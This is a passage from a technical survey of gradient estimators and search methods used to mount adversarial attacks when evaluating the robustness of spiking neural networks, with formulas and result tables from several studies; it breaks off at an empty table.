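| Gaussian | $\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(\alpha x)^2/2}$ | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
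| Sigmoid | $\alpha\,\sigma(\alpha x)\,(1-\sigma(\alpha x))$ | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Rectangular | $\frac{\alpha}{2}$ if $\lvert x\rvert \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangular | $\alpha(1-\alpha\lvert x\rvert)$ if $\lvert x\rvert \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$, otherwise 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The same $\alpha$ gives quite different widths for different shapes, so a paper that reports only "sharpness 2" has not specified its attack. The rectangular and triangular shapes are zero beyond a distance of $1/\alpha$ from the threshold, so a neuron that far away contributes nothing to the gradient.

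### How the gradient disappears

Raising the sharpness of the arctangent from 2 to 10 lowers the slope at distance 0.6 from about 0.22 to 0.056 and raises $G$ from 0.69 to 0.93. For a single neuron this hardly matters. But the input gradient contains one such factor for every spiking layer. Along a chain of ten neurons, each 0.6 below its threshold, the factors multiply to

$$0.22^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.056^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}.$$

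The sharper surrogate makes the gradient along this chain about a million times smaller.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every path from the loss to a pixel by the same factor would not affect them, apart from rounding. (In 16-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the second product would become zero and have no sign.) But the paths do not shrink equally. At sharpness 2, a neuron 0.05 from its threshold has a slope 4.4 times as large as one 0.6 away. At sharpness 10 the ratio is 56, and it compounds with every layer. The sign at each pixel then depends on a few chains of neurons that are all close to their thresholds, and the attack ignores the many other neurons that the perturbation might also have switched.

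A flat surrogate has the opposite fault of giving weight to neurons that the perturbation cannot make fire. If the perturbation can move a neuron's potential by at most 0.1, a neuron 0.6 below its threshold cannot fire and its true contribution is zero. The steep surrogate's slope of 0.056 is therefore closer to correct than the flat surrogate's 0.22. Across thousands of such neurons, the flat surrogate's errors can push pixels in the wrong direction. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, call the steep surrogate's fault gradient vanishing and the flat surrogate's fault gradient mismatch.

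The best sharpness therefore depends on how far the attack can move each potential. Suppose a potential varies evenly by up to $h$ in either direction. The neuron's chance of firing then rises with a slope of $1/(2h)$ when the unshifted potential is within $h$ of the threshold, and the slope is zero otherwise. This slope is the rectangular surrogate with $\alpha = 1/h$, so the best sharpness is about 2 for a potential that the attack can shift by 0.5, and about 10 for one that it can shift by 0.1. In a real network the reachable shift differs between layers, neurons and images, so no single value of $\alpha$ is best for all of them.

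### Why a good training surrogate can be a poor one for attacks

Training tolerates a poorly chosen surrogate slope much better than an attack does. The optimizer averages the gradient over many images and takes thousands of steps, and the weights adapt to whichever surrogate is in use. An attack uses the gradient for one image, with fixed weights and perhaps a few dozen steps. Also, the gradient for a weight in the last hidden layer passes through only one spiking layer, while the gradient for a pixel passes through all of them. A network can therefore learn well with a surrogate that leaves hardly any usable gradient at its input.

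Lun and colleagues similarly argue that even an attacker who knows the training surrogate gets unstable results from it, because it was designed to optimize the weights. They also note that an SNN deployed only for inference doesn't contain a surrogate, since the forward pass never uses one, so the attacker may be unable to find out which one the developers chose.

This ignorance does not hinder a robustness test, because the surrogate chosen to compute the gradient does not change the trained network's outputs or its true robust accuracy. An attacker may choose any surrogate, so a white-box test that allows only the training surrogate measures resistance to one particular attack.

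The choice matters most for networks whose training has shaped their potentials around a particular surrogate. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, treat the potentials in a layer as normally distributed, with a mean distance $\mu$ from the threshold and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of neurons inside the range of a triangular surrogate that reaches a distance $\gamma$ to either side is

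$$\Omega = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu+\gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean 0.5 below the threshold and a standard deviation of 0.5, a surrogate with $\gamma = 1$ reaches 84% of the neurons and one with $\gamma = 0.25$ reaches 24%.

Jiang and colleagues use $\Omega$ as a training penalty. Their SNNs learn to keep potentials out of the surrogate's range, which makes the input gradient smaller. Having fewer neurons near the threshold could make the network more stable or only weaken the attack. An attacker who doubled $\gamma$ would bring many of the excluded neurons back into the surrogate's range. They report that the benefit also holds with other surrogates and other gradient approximations. This counts against a pure masking effect, but it can't exclude one for estimators they did not try.

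### The spike-shuffling test

Another family of estimators differentiates firing rates instead of following individual spikes. It relies on the assumption that an SNN for image classification carries its information in how often neurons fire, with hardly any in when they fire. Bu and colleagues tested this on VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by shuffling the spikes as in their CIFAR10-DVS network, which destroys the timing but keeps every spike count. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

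| Training | Time steps | Leak factor | Reset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 16 | 1.0 | Subtracts threshold | 93.25 | 93.36 |
| Direct | 8 | 1.0 | Subtracts threshold | 92.75 | 92.09 |
| Direct | 8 | 1.0 | To zero | 93.06 | 92.21 |
| Direct | 8 | 0.9 | To zero | 93.03 | 92.55 |
| Direct | 8 | 0.5 | To zero | 91.48 | 91.23 |

No network lost as much as one point of accuracy in the shuffling test, and the converted SNN gained slightly. Firing rates are therefore enough to classify clean CIFAR-10 images. A rate-based attack also relies on the estimator correctly predicting how the loss changes with the rates, including on perturbed images near a decision boundary. The shuffling test did not measure the loss or use perturbed images.

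### Rate-based estimators: BPTR and RGA

Let $r$ be a neuron's firing rate, its spike count divided by the number of time steps, and let $I$ be its average weighted input. For the vectors of rates and inputs in each layer, the chain rule becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r^{l-1}} = (W^l)^\top \left( \frac{\partial r^l}{\partial I^l} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial r^l} \right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The SNN still runs forward with real spikes, but the backward pass has no time steps left in it. Ding and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 as Backward Pass Through Rate (BPTR), which differentiates the loss with respect to average firing rates. What remains is to choose the slope $\partial r/\partial I$.

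Bu and colleagues' Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA) derives the slope from a neuron that receives a constant input. Such a neuron, if it resets to zero after each spike, fires at the rate

$$r = \left\lceil \log_\beta\left(1 - \frac{\theta(1-\beta)}{I}\right) \right\rceil^{-1}.$$

The logarithm is the number of steps per spike from the earlier formula for leaky neurons, and the brackets round it up to a whole number. For the example neuron with an input of 0.7, the logarithm is 1.8, so the neuron fires every second step and the rate is 0.5. The neuron never fires if its input is below $(1-\beta)\theta$, which is 0.5 here, and fires at every step if its input is above $\theta$.

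This curve is a staircase, and its slope is again zero almost everywhere. Without the rounding, the slope would still be zero outside the range from $(1-\beta)\theta$ to $\theta$ and would grow without limit just above the lower end. RGA therefore replaces the curve with two straight lines whose slopes are

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} = \begin{cases} \gamma, & 0 \le I \le (1-\beta)\theta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma\theta(1-\beta)}{(c-1+\beta)\,\theta}, & (1-\beta)\theta < I \le c\,\theta \\[4pt] 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

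Bu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c = 2$. (They write $\beta$ for $c$ and $\lambda$ for the leak factor.) $\gamma$ gives some gradient to neurons that the leak keeps silent. They added $c$, which extends the second line beyond the threshold, because many neurons in a trained VGG-11 had an average input above the threshold and still did not fire at every step. The second line's slope is $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$ for the example neuron and $1/(c\theta) = 0.5$ for a neuron without a leak.

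These slopes are much larger than those of a surrogate at a typical distance from the threshold. Over ten layers, a slope of 0.6 per layer gives a product of 0.006, about 20,000 times the product for an arctangent surrogate with sharpness 2 at a distance of 0.6 from the threshold. Rate-based gradients rarely vanish, except where a neuron's average input is negative or above $c\theta$.

RGA's weakness is that it assumes a constant input. Suppose a neuron has no leak, a threshold of 1 and four time steps, and its weighted inputs average 0.6. If each input is 0.6, it fires twice. If the first three are 0 and the last is 2.4, it fires once. If the inputs are 2.2, 2.2, −1 and −1, it fires three times. RGA assigns the same slope in all three cases. It also needs a fixed threshold and a reset to derive its curve. In the parallel spiking neuron (PSN), each potential is a learned mixture of the inputs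 at all time steps, each step has its own learned threshold, and nothing resets the potential. Wang and colleagues therefore could not apply BPTR or RGA to it.

### Combining rate and timing: HART

Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, start from the information that firing rates leave out. For a neuron with no leak, a threshold of 1 and a reset that subtracts the threshold, the rate is exactly

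$$r = I - \frac{V}{T},$$

where $V$ is the potential left over after the last of $T$ steps. An input of 0.7 over four steps adds up to 2.8, the neuron fires twice, 0.8 is left over, and the rate is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. The leftover depends on the order in which the inputs arrive, so Hao and colleagues treat it as the timing information that the SNN keeps. With a leak, the charge lost along the way is also part of it. If the potentials follow a uniform distribution, their measure of this information is proportional to

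$$\frac{(T-1)(1-\beta)^2 + 1}{T^2}.$$

It grows with a stronger leak and shrinks with more steps. With four steps, it is 0.109 at a leak factor of 0.5 and 0.063 without a leak.

The shuffling results don't fit neatly with this. Among the three directly trained networks that reset to zero, the one with the strongest leak lost the least accuracy when Bu and colleagues shuffled its spikes. But the differences are only fractions of a point, and shuffling measures how much the final answer depends on spike order, while the other test measures how much firing rates vary for the same average input. A network may keep timing information in its potentials without using it to classify.

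Hao and colleagues' estimator, HART, keeps the surrogate at each time step but simplifies the path through time. It first removes the terms that link one step's potential to the next, including the reset. It then averages what is left over the time steps:

$$\bar\delta^l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g\big(U^l[t]-\theta\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial S^l[t]}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial S^{l-1}[t]} = (W^l)^\top \bar\delta^l \ \text{ for every } t.$$

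Because each layer passes the same gradient to every time step of the layer below, a neuron's slope is the average of its surrogate values. The program can add up those values during the forward pass and then run a single backward pass, as it would for an ANN.

The surrogate is a triangle with an adjustable reach $\gamma$ (unrelated to RGA's $\gamma$):

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max(\gamma - |x|,\, 0).$$

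With $\gamma = 1$, the example neuron has values of 0.70, 0.95, 0.23 and 0.81, which average 0.67. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the values are 0, 3.2, 0 and 1.0, which average 1.05, and the step at which the neuron fired contributes about three quarters of that. A large $\gamma$ gives similar slopes to neurons with the same average input, so HART behaves like a rate-based estimator, while a small $\gamma$ makes the slope depend on what happened at particular steps. Hao and colleagues advise a smaller $\gamma$ for SNNs with a stronger leak. The attack's success tends to have a single peak as $\gamma$ changes, so trying a few evenly spaced values is usually enough to find a good one.

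They prove that HART matches a rate gradient on average, but the proof assumes a reset that subtracts the threshold, uniformly distributed potentials and a rough proportionality between mean potential and input. Wang and colleagues found HART weak against PSN neurons, which have none of the dynamics HART is based on. HART is also limited on event-camera data. The input gradient is identical in every time bin by the formula above, so an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to change but not when to change them.

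### Fitting the surrogate to the potentials: PDSG

RGA uses the same constants for every network, and HART has a single reach for the whole network. Lun and colleagues argue that the surrogate should depend on the network under attack. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) measures the spread of the membrane potentials while the SNN runs and uses it to shape the surrogate. The backward pass is otherwise the same as in STBP.

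For example, suppose the surrogate is Gaussian and the potentials have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one layer and 1.0 in another. A fixed sharpness of $\alpha = 5$, which gives the Gaussian a width of 0.2, suits the first layer because most neurons there lie within about one width of the threshold. In the second layer, a neuron one standard deviation from the threshold is five widths away, so its slope is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Setting the width to each layer's own standard deviation keeps $\alpha$ at 5 in the first layer and lowers it to 1 in the second, which raises the same neuron's slope to 0.24.

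PDSG also corrects an imbalance between silent and firing neurons. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18, Lun and colleagues found that the gradients clustered below the threshold, so the attack depended mainly on silent neurons that might fire rather than firing neurons that might be silenced. PDSG recalibrates the surrogate to give both groups similar weight.

The method assumes that one measure of spread describes a whole group of neurons. Wang and colleagues object that PDSG takes its statistics from a batch of images rather than from each image separately. A neuron that is far from its threshold on most images but close to it on one gets a surrogate that is too flat for that image. Using batch statistics also means that an image's gradient can depend on which other images share its batch, which makes results harder to reproduce.

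### A sharpness for every neuron: ASSG

The Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), from Wang and colleagues, sets the surrogate's sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image. It makes the surrogate as sharp as possible while keeping gradient vanishing within a chosen limit.

The argument rests on the shape of $G$. A surrogate never rises with distance from the threshold, so $G$ climbs quickly at first and then ever more slowly, which makes it a concave function. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Let $|u|$ be the neuron's distance from the threshold, which varies as the attack changes the image. With $G$ written for sharpness 1, so that $G(\alpha|u|)$ is the value at sharpness $\alpha$,

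$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\alpha |u|)\big] \le G\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}|u|\big) \le A \quad \text{whenever} \quad \alpha \le \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}|u|}.$$

The tester picks the ceiling $A$, and ASSG uses the largest sharpness that the bound allows, $\alpha = \omega/\mathbb{E}|u|$ with $\omega = G^{-1}(A)$. For the arctangent,

$$\omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right).$$

With $A = 0.87$, $\omega$ is 3.07. A neuron with an average distance of 0.6 gets a sharpness of 5.1 and has a slope of 0.11 at that distance. A neuron with an average distance of 0.05 gets a sharpness of 61 and has a slope of 1.3. The second slope is about 12 times the first, whereas a fixed sharpness of 10 would make it 56 times as large at these distances. In Wang and colleagues' test with this ceiling, the values of $G$ across the SNN clustered tightly around 0.87, while fixed sharpness values spread them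 widely.

The average distance is unknown in advance, so ASSG estimates it during the attack. At iteration $k$, each neuron updates a running average $M$ of its distance and a running average $D$ of how far the distance strays from $M$:

$$M_k = \beta_1 M_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,|u_k|,$$

$$D_k = \beta_2 D_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\big|\,|u_k| - M_k\,\big|,$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k + \gamma D_k}.$$

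The term with $D$ lowers the sharpness for neurons whose distance fluctuates, to guard against underestimating the average. According to the supplement by Wang and colleagues, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 0.9, $\gamma$ is 1.5, and $M$ and $D$ start at 1 and 0. For SNNs with Poisson encoding, both $\beta$ values are 0.99, and the sharpness stays fixed while the attack averages over random draws. Wang and colleagues search for the best $A$ between 0.82 and 0.90.

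These settings make ASSG slow to adapt. For a neuron that stays 0.6 from its threshold throughout, the sharpness should approach 5.1, but it is 3.0 after the first iteration, 3.2 after the tenth and 5.0 only after the fiftieth. FGSM or a ten-step PGD attack would therefore use sharpness values close to the starting ones, so neither really tests ASSG. Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations by default, with their own optimizer.

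The bound also doesn't guarantee that the gradient has the right sign, because it only limits how much the gradient vanishes. Gygax and Zenke found wrong signs in a tiny network, and the same could happen here. The tester also has to search over $A$, which takes additional runs for each network.

Each run is also more expensive. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Wang and colleagues timed 100 attack steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

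| Estimator | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| BPTR | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| RGA | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| HART | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| STBP | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| PDSG | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| ASSG | 15.4 | 13.6 |

ASSG takes about twice as long as the rate-based methods and a third longer than STBP, which is practical for a test set of 10,000 images. HART was no faster than STBP here, though the implementation may not have used HART's single backward pass.

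### Attacks on single time steps

The estimators so far usually end in one gradient for the whole input. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity*, keep the gradients of the individual time steps apart. Their Temporal Granularity Attack (TG-Attack) perturbs the input at each step according to the gradient at that step. In its one-step form, this means

$$x_{\text{adv}}[t] = x[t] + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x[t]} L\big).$$

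Suppose the loss has slopes of 3, −1, −1 and −0.5 with respect to one pixel at four time steps. Their average is slightly positive, so an attack with a shared gradient raises the pixel at every step and increases the loss by about $0.5\epsilon$. TG-Attack raises the pixel at the first step and lowers it at the other three, which increases the loss by about $5.5\epsilon$.

This extra power comes from a larger set of allowed changes. On a still image, TG-Attack perturbs each time step's copy separately, so its CIFAR-10 results should not be compared with results for ANNs. On event-camera recordings, which are already sequences, the attack is legitimate if the ANN receives the same time bins and the attacker can perturb each of them. On binary grids, the tester must also convert the real-valued gradient into whole events, which the formula above doesn't do.

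*On the Role of Temporal Granularity* also offers a way to find the vulnerable steps without running an attack. It measures how much a small perturbation $e$ at step $t$ changes the predicted class probabilities $f(y)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The first-order effect cancels because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

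$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F_t\, e, \qquad F_t = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla \log f(y)\, \nabla \log f(y)^\top\big],$$

with gradients taken with respect to the input at step $t$. Large entries in $F_t$ mark a sensitive step. The supplement to *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* presents this form as an approximation that drops a term with second derivatives to save computation. For a smooth network the dropped term is exactly zero, again because the probabilities add up to 1. An SNN isn't smooth, though, and the gradients in $F_t$ come from a surrogate. If that surrogate vanishes at some step, the step will look insensitive whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

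Kang and colleagues also backpropagate at the level of single time steps, but they do so to make attacks fast enough for real-time use, where waiting for every time step of the SNN takes too long. A robustness test has no such deadline, so a tester has little reason to accept a weaker gradient to save time.

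## How far measured robustness falls under stronger attacks

If two attacks with the same perturbation limit leave the same SNN with different accuracies, the weaker attack overestimates the SNN's robust accuracy by at least the difference. Two groups have compared attacks this way on many SNNs. In the most extreme case, changing only the surrogate lowered measured robust accuracy by almost 70 percentage points.

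### Changing only the surrogate

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on each SNN with seven surrogates in the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. They used 1,000 correctly classified images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for ImageNet. The next table gives the success rates in percent for undefended SNNs at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 started from ANN weights, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 directly trained, CIFAR-10 | SEW-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SEW-ResNet18, ImageNet |
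|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Triangular | 93.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 99.9 |
| Gaussian | 93.1 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| Rectangular | 90.2 | 75.1 | 85.1 | 94.8 |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5 | 17.4 | 83.0 | 99.9 |
| Sigmoid | 41.7 | 78.8 | 64.3 | 99.9 |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8 | 19.6 | 85.9 | 100.0 |

The arctangent did well on all four networks, but no shape was best on all of them. The piecewise exponential was the worst for one VGG-16 and close to the worst for the other, yet it matched the arctangent on ImageNet.

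The directly trained VGG-16 had a clean accuracy of 89.2%. A tester would have reported a robust accuracy of about 74% with the fast sigmoid, but only about 5% with the arctangent. On CIFAR-100, the fast sigmoid's success rate against the same type of network stayed between 16.6% and 19.8% as the limit rose fivefold, from 0.0062 to 0.031. The attack gained almost nothing from the much larger limit, so it wasn't following a useful gradient.

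The two sigmoid shapes are very flat, and the resulting gradient mismatch may explain some of these failures. At a distance of 3 from the threshold, the sigmoid still has 18% of its peak slope and the fast sigmoid 12%, compared with 1% for the arctangent. But flatness can't fully explain the failures, because the ordinary sigmoid worked fairly well on the directly trained VGG-16 and the fast sigmoid did not.

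### The same test on defended SNNs

Xu and colleagues also attacked SNNs trained for robustness in four ways. One method adds images generated by a diffusion model to TRADES training. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops PGD once it has fooled the network. HIRE adds crafted noise to the input during training, and TIC controls how information spreads over the time steps. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for 40 steps of Auto-PGD with the least and most successful surrogates. The robust accuracies are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed.

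| Training | Clean accuracy | Success, weakest surrogate | Success, strongest surrogate | Robust accuracy, weakest | Robust accuracy, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion images | 66.8 | 34.1 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 29.4 |
| FAT | 73.2 | 54.6 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| HIRE | 89.0 | 31.3 | 98.5 | 61.1 | 1.3 |
| TIC | 92.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The choice of surrogate gradient can change which of two SNNs looks more robust, even if the tester uses the same one on both. When attacked using the piecewise exponential surrogate, the HIRE network kept 61% accuracy and the network trained with diffusion images kept 40%. With the strongest surrogate for each network, the HIRE network kept 1% and the other kept 29%.

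The 98.5% for HIRE came from an eighth surrogate, STDB, named after the backpropagation method behind HIRE. The best of the usual seven, the fast sigmoid, reached 93.6%. But on CIFAR-100, attacks using STDB fooled the HIRE network on only 68.0% of images, compared with 95.9% for the triangular surrogate. The surrogate associated with the training method is therefore not always the best choice.

An attack's success can depend as much on the search method as on the surrogate gradient. Against the SNN trained with diffusion images, attacks using the arctangent surrogate succeeded on 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images with 40 steps of PGD and on 55.4% with Auto-PGD. Five of the seven surrogates had similar success rates under Auto-PGD, between 54.4% and 56.0%.

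Because the best surrogate varies, Xu and colleagues built Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE), an attack that can switch surrogates at every step. It computes a trial step with each surrogate, runs the SNN on each resulting image, and keeps the image with the highest loss. These losses are exact, unlike the surrogate gradients. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass per surrogate.

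Tests of MDSE used pairs of networks and counted a success only when one image fooled both. For the FAT and HIRE networks on CIFAR-10, letting the attack choose among several surrogate gradients raised the success rate from 22.6% to 47.1%. For the FAT network and the one trained with diffusion images, the rate was 23.2% with the arctangent alone, 28.4% with four surrogate gradients, 27.6% with five and 29.7% with seven. Adding surrogate gradients can occasionally lower the rate, because the step that raises the loss most now is not always the best start for later steps. These rates are not comparable with those for single networks, but a tester could use the same selection rule on a single SNN.

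### Changing both the estimator and the search

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues combined six gradient estimators with two search methods, Auto-PGD and their own SA-PGD. They tested SEW-ResNet19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four time steps, and VGG9 on CIFAR10-DVS with eight. They trained all the networks adversarially, using five PGD steps. Two versions of the training added a regularization term. RAT limits how much each layer can amplify a perturbation, and SR encourages sparse gradients. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

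Their paper does not define the base of the success rate, but the rate is almost certainly the share of all test images misclassified under attack, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. The SNN with standard adversarial training classified 7,869 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If only those images counted, the published rate of 63.94% for RGA with Auto-PGD would be impossible, because 5,031 errors would give 63.93% and 5,032 would give 63.95%. Other rates are higher than the SNN's clean accuracy of 78.69%, so the errors must include images that it misclassified before the attack.

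The next table makes this conversion. STBP is backpropagation with the surrogate from training, and ASSG adapts the surrogate's sharpness to each neuron.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | STBP, Auto-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 78.7 | 24.6 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | RAT | 80.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard with SR | 77.9 | 39.2 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
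| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.1 | 33.7 | 24.1 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 51.9 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.1 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Standard adversarial | 79.7 | 63.9 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | TRADES | 76.6 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 63.2 |

For the first SNN, attack success rose from 75.38% to 88.44%, which cut robust accuracy by more than half. The better gradient estimator accounted for 8.7 points of the rise and the better search method, SA-PGD, for another 4.4. SA-PGD did not help with STBP, where success stayed at about 75%. A better search method apparently helps only if the gradient is good enough.

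Much of the gain is possible without ASSG. When Wang and colleagues searched for the best fixed sharpness of an arctangent surrogate, SA-PGD succeeded on 84.0% of images, nine percentage points more than with STBP. Making the sharpness adaptive added another 4.4 points. This comparison is fairer to the older approach than the main results, for which they tuned ASSG's settings to each network but kept RGA and PDSG at the values from their original papers.

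Even 11.6% is an upper bound on the first SNN's true robust accuracy. Attack success rose from 88.4% to 89.3% when the ASSG coefficient that lowers sharpness for fluctuating neurons increased from 1.5 to 3.5, and it was still rising at the largest value tested.

### How SA-PGD takes a step

Stable Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (SA-PGD) is a search method for gradients that often point in the wrong direction. Ordinary PGD moves a pixel value by a full step even if its gradient changes sign at each iteration. SA-PGD uses the gradient's recent history to shorten such steps. With $g_k$ as the estimated input gradient at iteration $k$, it computes

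$$m_k = \beta_m m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert_1}, \qquad v_k = \beta_v v_{k-1} + \frac{g_k^2}{\lVert g_k^2\rVert_1},$$

$$t_k = \operatorname{clip}\left(\eta_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\xi},\ -\eta_k,\ \eta_k\right), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi(x_k + t_k).$$

One iteration goes as follows:

1. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that its overall size doesn't matter, and add it to half of the previous momentum $m$ ($\beta_m = 0.5$).
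2. Square each entry of the gradient, scale the squares in the same way, and add them to 80% of the previous $v$ ($\beta_v = 0.8$).
3. Divide the momentum by the square root of $v$, with a tiny $\xi$ to prevent division by zero, and multiply by the step size $\eta_k$.
4. Clip the change in each pixel value to at most $\eta_k$ in either direction.
5. Apply the change and project the image back into the allowed range.

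The step size follows the same rules as in Auto-PGD. Suppose the gradients of two pixel values have the same constant size, but one keeps its sign while the other alternates between positive and negative. The two pixel values have equal $v$, but the momentum builds up to 2 units for the first and only two thirds of a unit for the second, so the first moves three times as far.

To test the effect of the clipping, Wang and colleagues also ran an attack based on the Adam optimizer, without the clip. It beat Auto-PGD with few iterations but fell behind with many, which they attribute to the missing clip. However, the Adam attack differs from SA-PGD in other ways, including step size. In the formulas above, SA-PGD's first step moves each value by $\eta$ times $\lVert g\rVert_2 / \lVert g\rVert_1$, which is about 2% of $\eta$ for 3,072 values with normally distributed gradients. Adam's first step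 is almost exactly $\eta$. Smaller steps may therefore explain part of SA-PGD's stability. Anyone who reimplements the attack should check the step size against the code that Wang and colleagues released.

### Why a few steps are not enough

Wang and colleagues ran several search methods with ASSG for up to 1,000 iterations. At the end, every method's success rate was still rising slightly, and the loss under SA-PGD was only beginning to level off. On an adversarially trained SNN, an attack that stops after 10 or 20 steps can therefore have a much lower success rate than a longer one.

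The number of attack steps can also change which estimator looks best. STBP and HART reached higher losses than ASSG early in the attack, but their losses then leveled off while ASSG's kept rising and overtook them.

This may explain why results disagree on RGA and PDSG, which both beat STBP in the papers that proposed them. But on the CIFAR-10 SNN with standard adversarial training, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.9% of images with RGA, 69.3% with PDSG and 75.4% with STBP. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies gave an advantage to methods that raise the loss quickly at first, because they ran PGD for only ten iterations. Bu and colleagues used five.

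Another difference, besides the number of steps, is that Bu and colleagues tested RGA on SNNs without adversarial training, which left RGA little room to improve the attacks. Against their VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps and no leak, RGA raised FGSM's success rate from 86.3% to 93.7%, but five-step PGD succeeded on more than 99% of images with either estimator.

The neuron models also differed. The default LIF neuron in the later study multiplies its input by one minus the leak factor, while the firing-rate curve behind RGA assumes an unscaled input. This mismatch can't be the main reason for RGA's poor result, because RGA still reached only 63.5%, compared with 71.9% for STBP, when Wang and colleagues used a LIF neuron with unscaled input. Running both estimators for 5, 10 and 100 steps on the same adversarially trained SNN would test the explanation.

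Long attacks are practical at this scale. At ASSG's measured speed, 100 iterations on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about ten minutes, and 1,000 iterations take about 100 minutes. In a little over three hours, a tester could try all nine ASSG settings for 100 iterations each and then run the best one for 1,000.

### Stronger attacks change the order of SNNs

A stronger attack lowers the accuracy of some SNNs more than others, so older comparisons may rank them incorrectly. The next table shows this for five SNNs, using more of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, converted into robust accuracy. All five had standard adversarial training and four time steps.

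| Network | Neuron | Clean | STBP, Auto-PGD | HART, SA-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet19 | LIF | 78.7 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 11.6 |
| SEW-ResNet19 | IF | 77.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| SEW-ResNet19 | PSN | 77.4 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 1.4 |
| SEW-ResNet43 | LIF | 74.8 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 8.6 |
| VGG9 | LIF | 82.1 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 11.8 |

The network with parallel spiking neurons (PSN) is the clearest example of measured robustness falling under a stronger attack. It appeared by far the most robust of the five networks under HART, which was not designed for such neurons and succeeded on only 43.43% of images. ASSG succeeded on 98.56%, which makes the PSN network the least robust.

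The comparison between network depths also reverses, though by less. Under STBP with Auto-PGD, the 43-layer SNN looks 2.6 points more robust than the 19-layer one with the same neurons, but under the strongest attack it is 3.0 points less robust, perhaps because the surrogate's errors build up over more layers. Depth, neuron type and training method can all change how far a weaker attack falls short of the strongest one, so a tester can't correct an old result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

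### Bu and colleagues' comparison with an ANN

The experiments so far compare attacks only on SNNs, but Bu and colleagues also included an ANN. They trained six VGG-11 SNNs on CIFAR-10 with leak factors from 0.5 to 1, and one VGG-11 ANN with quantized (rounded) activations. They attacked the ANN with white-box FGSM and each SNN with two versions of FGSM, one using STBP and the other RGA.

With STBP, the success rates for the SNNs varied around the ANN's rate, so some SNNs looked more robust than the ANN and others less. With RGA, all six SNNs were easier to fool than the ANN. Bu and colleagues give these rates only as a graph, whose axis runs from 75% to 100%, but they print numbers for VGG-11 SNNs with three of the leak factors in their main tests. At 8/255 and eight time steps, the success rates of FGSM were:

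| Leak factor | STBP | RGA |
|---|---|---|
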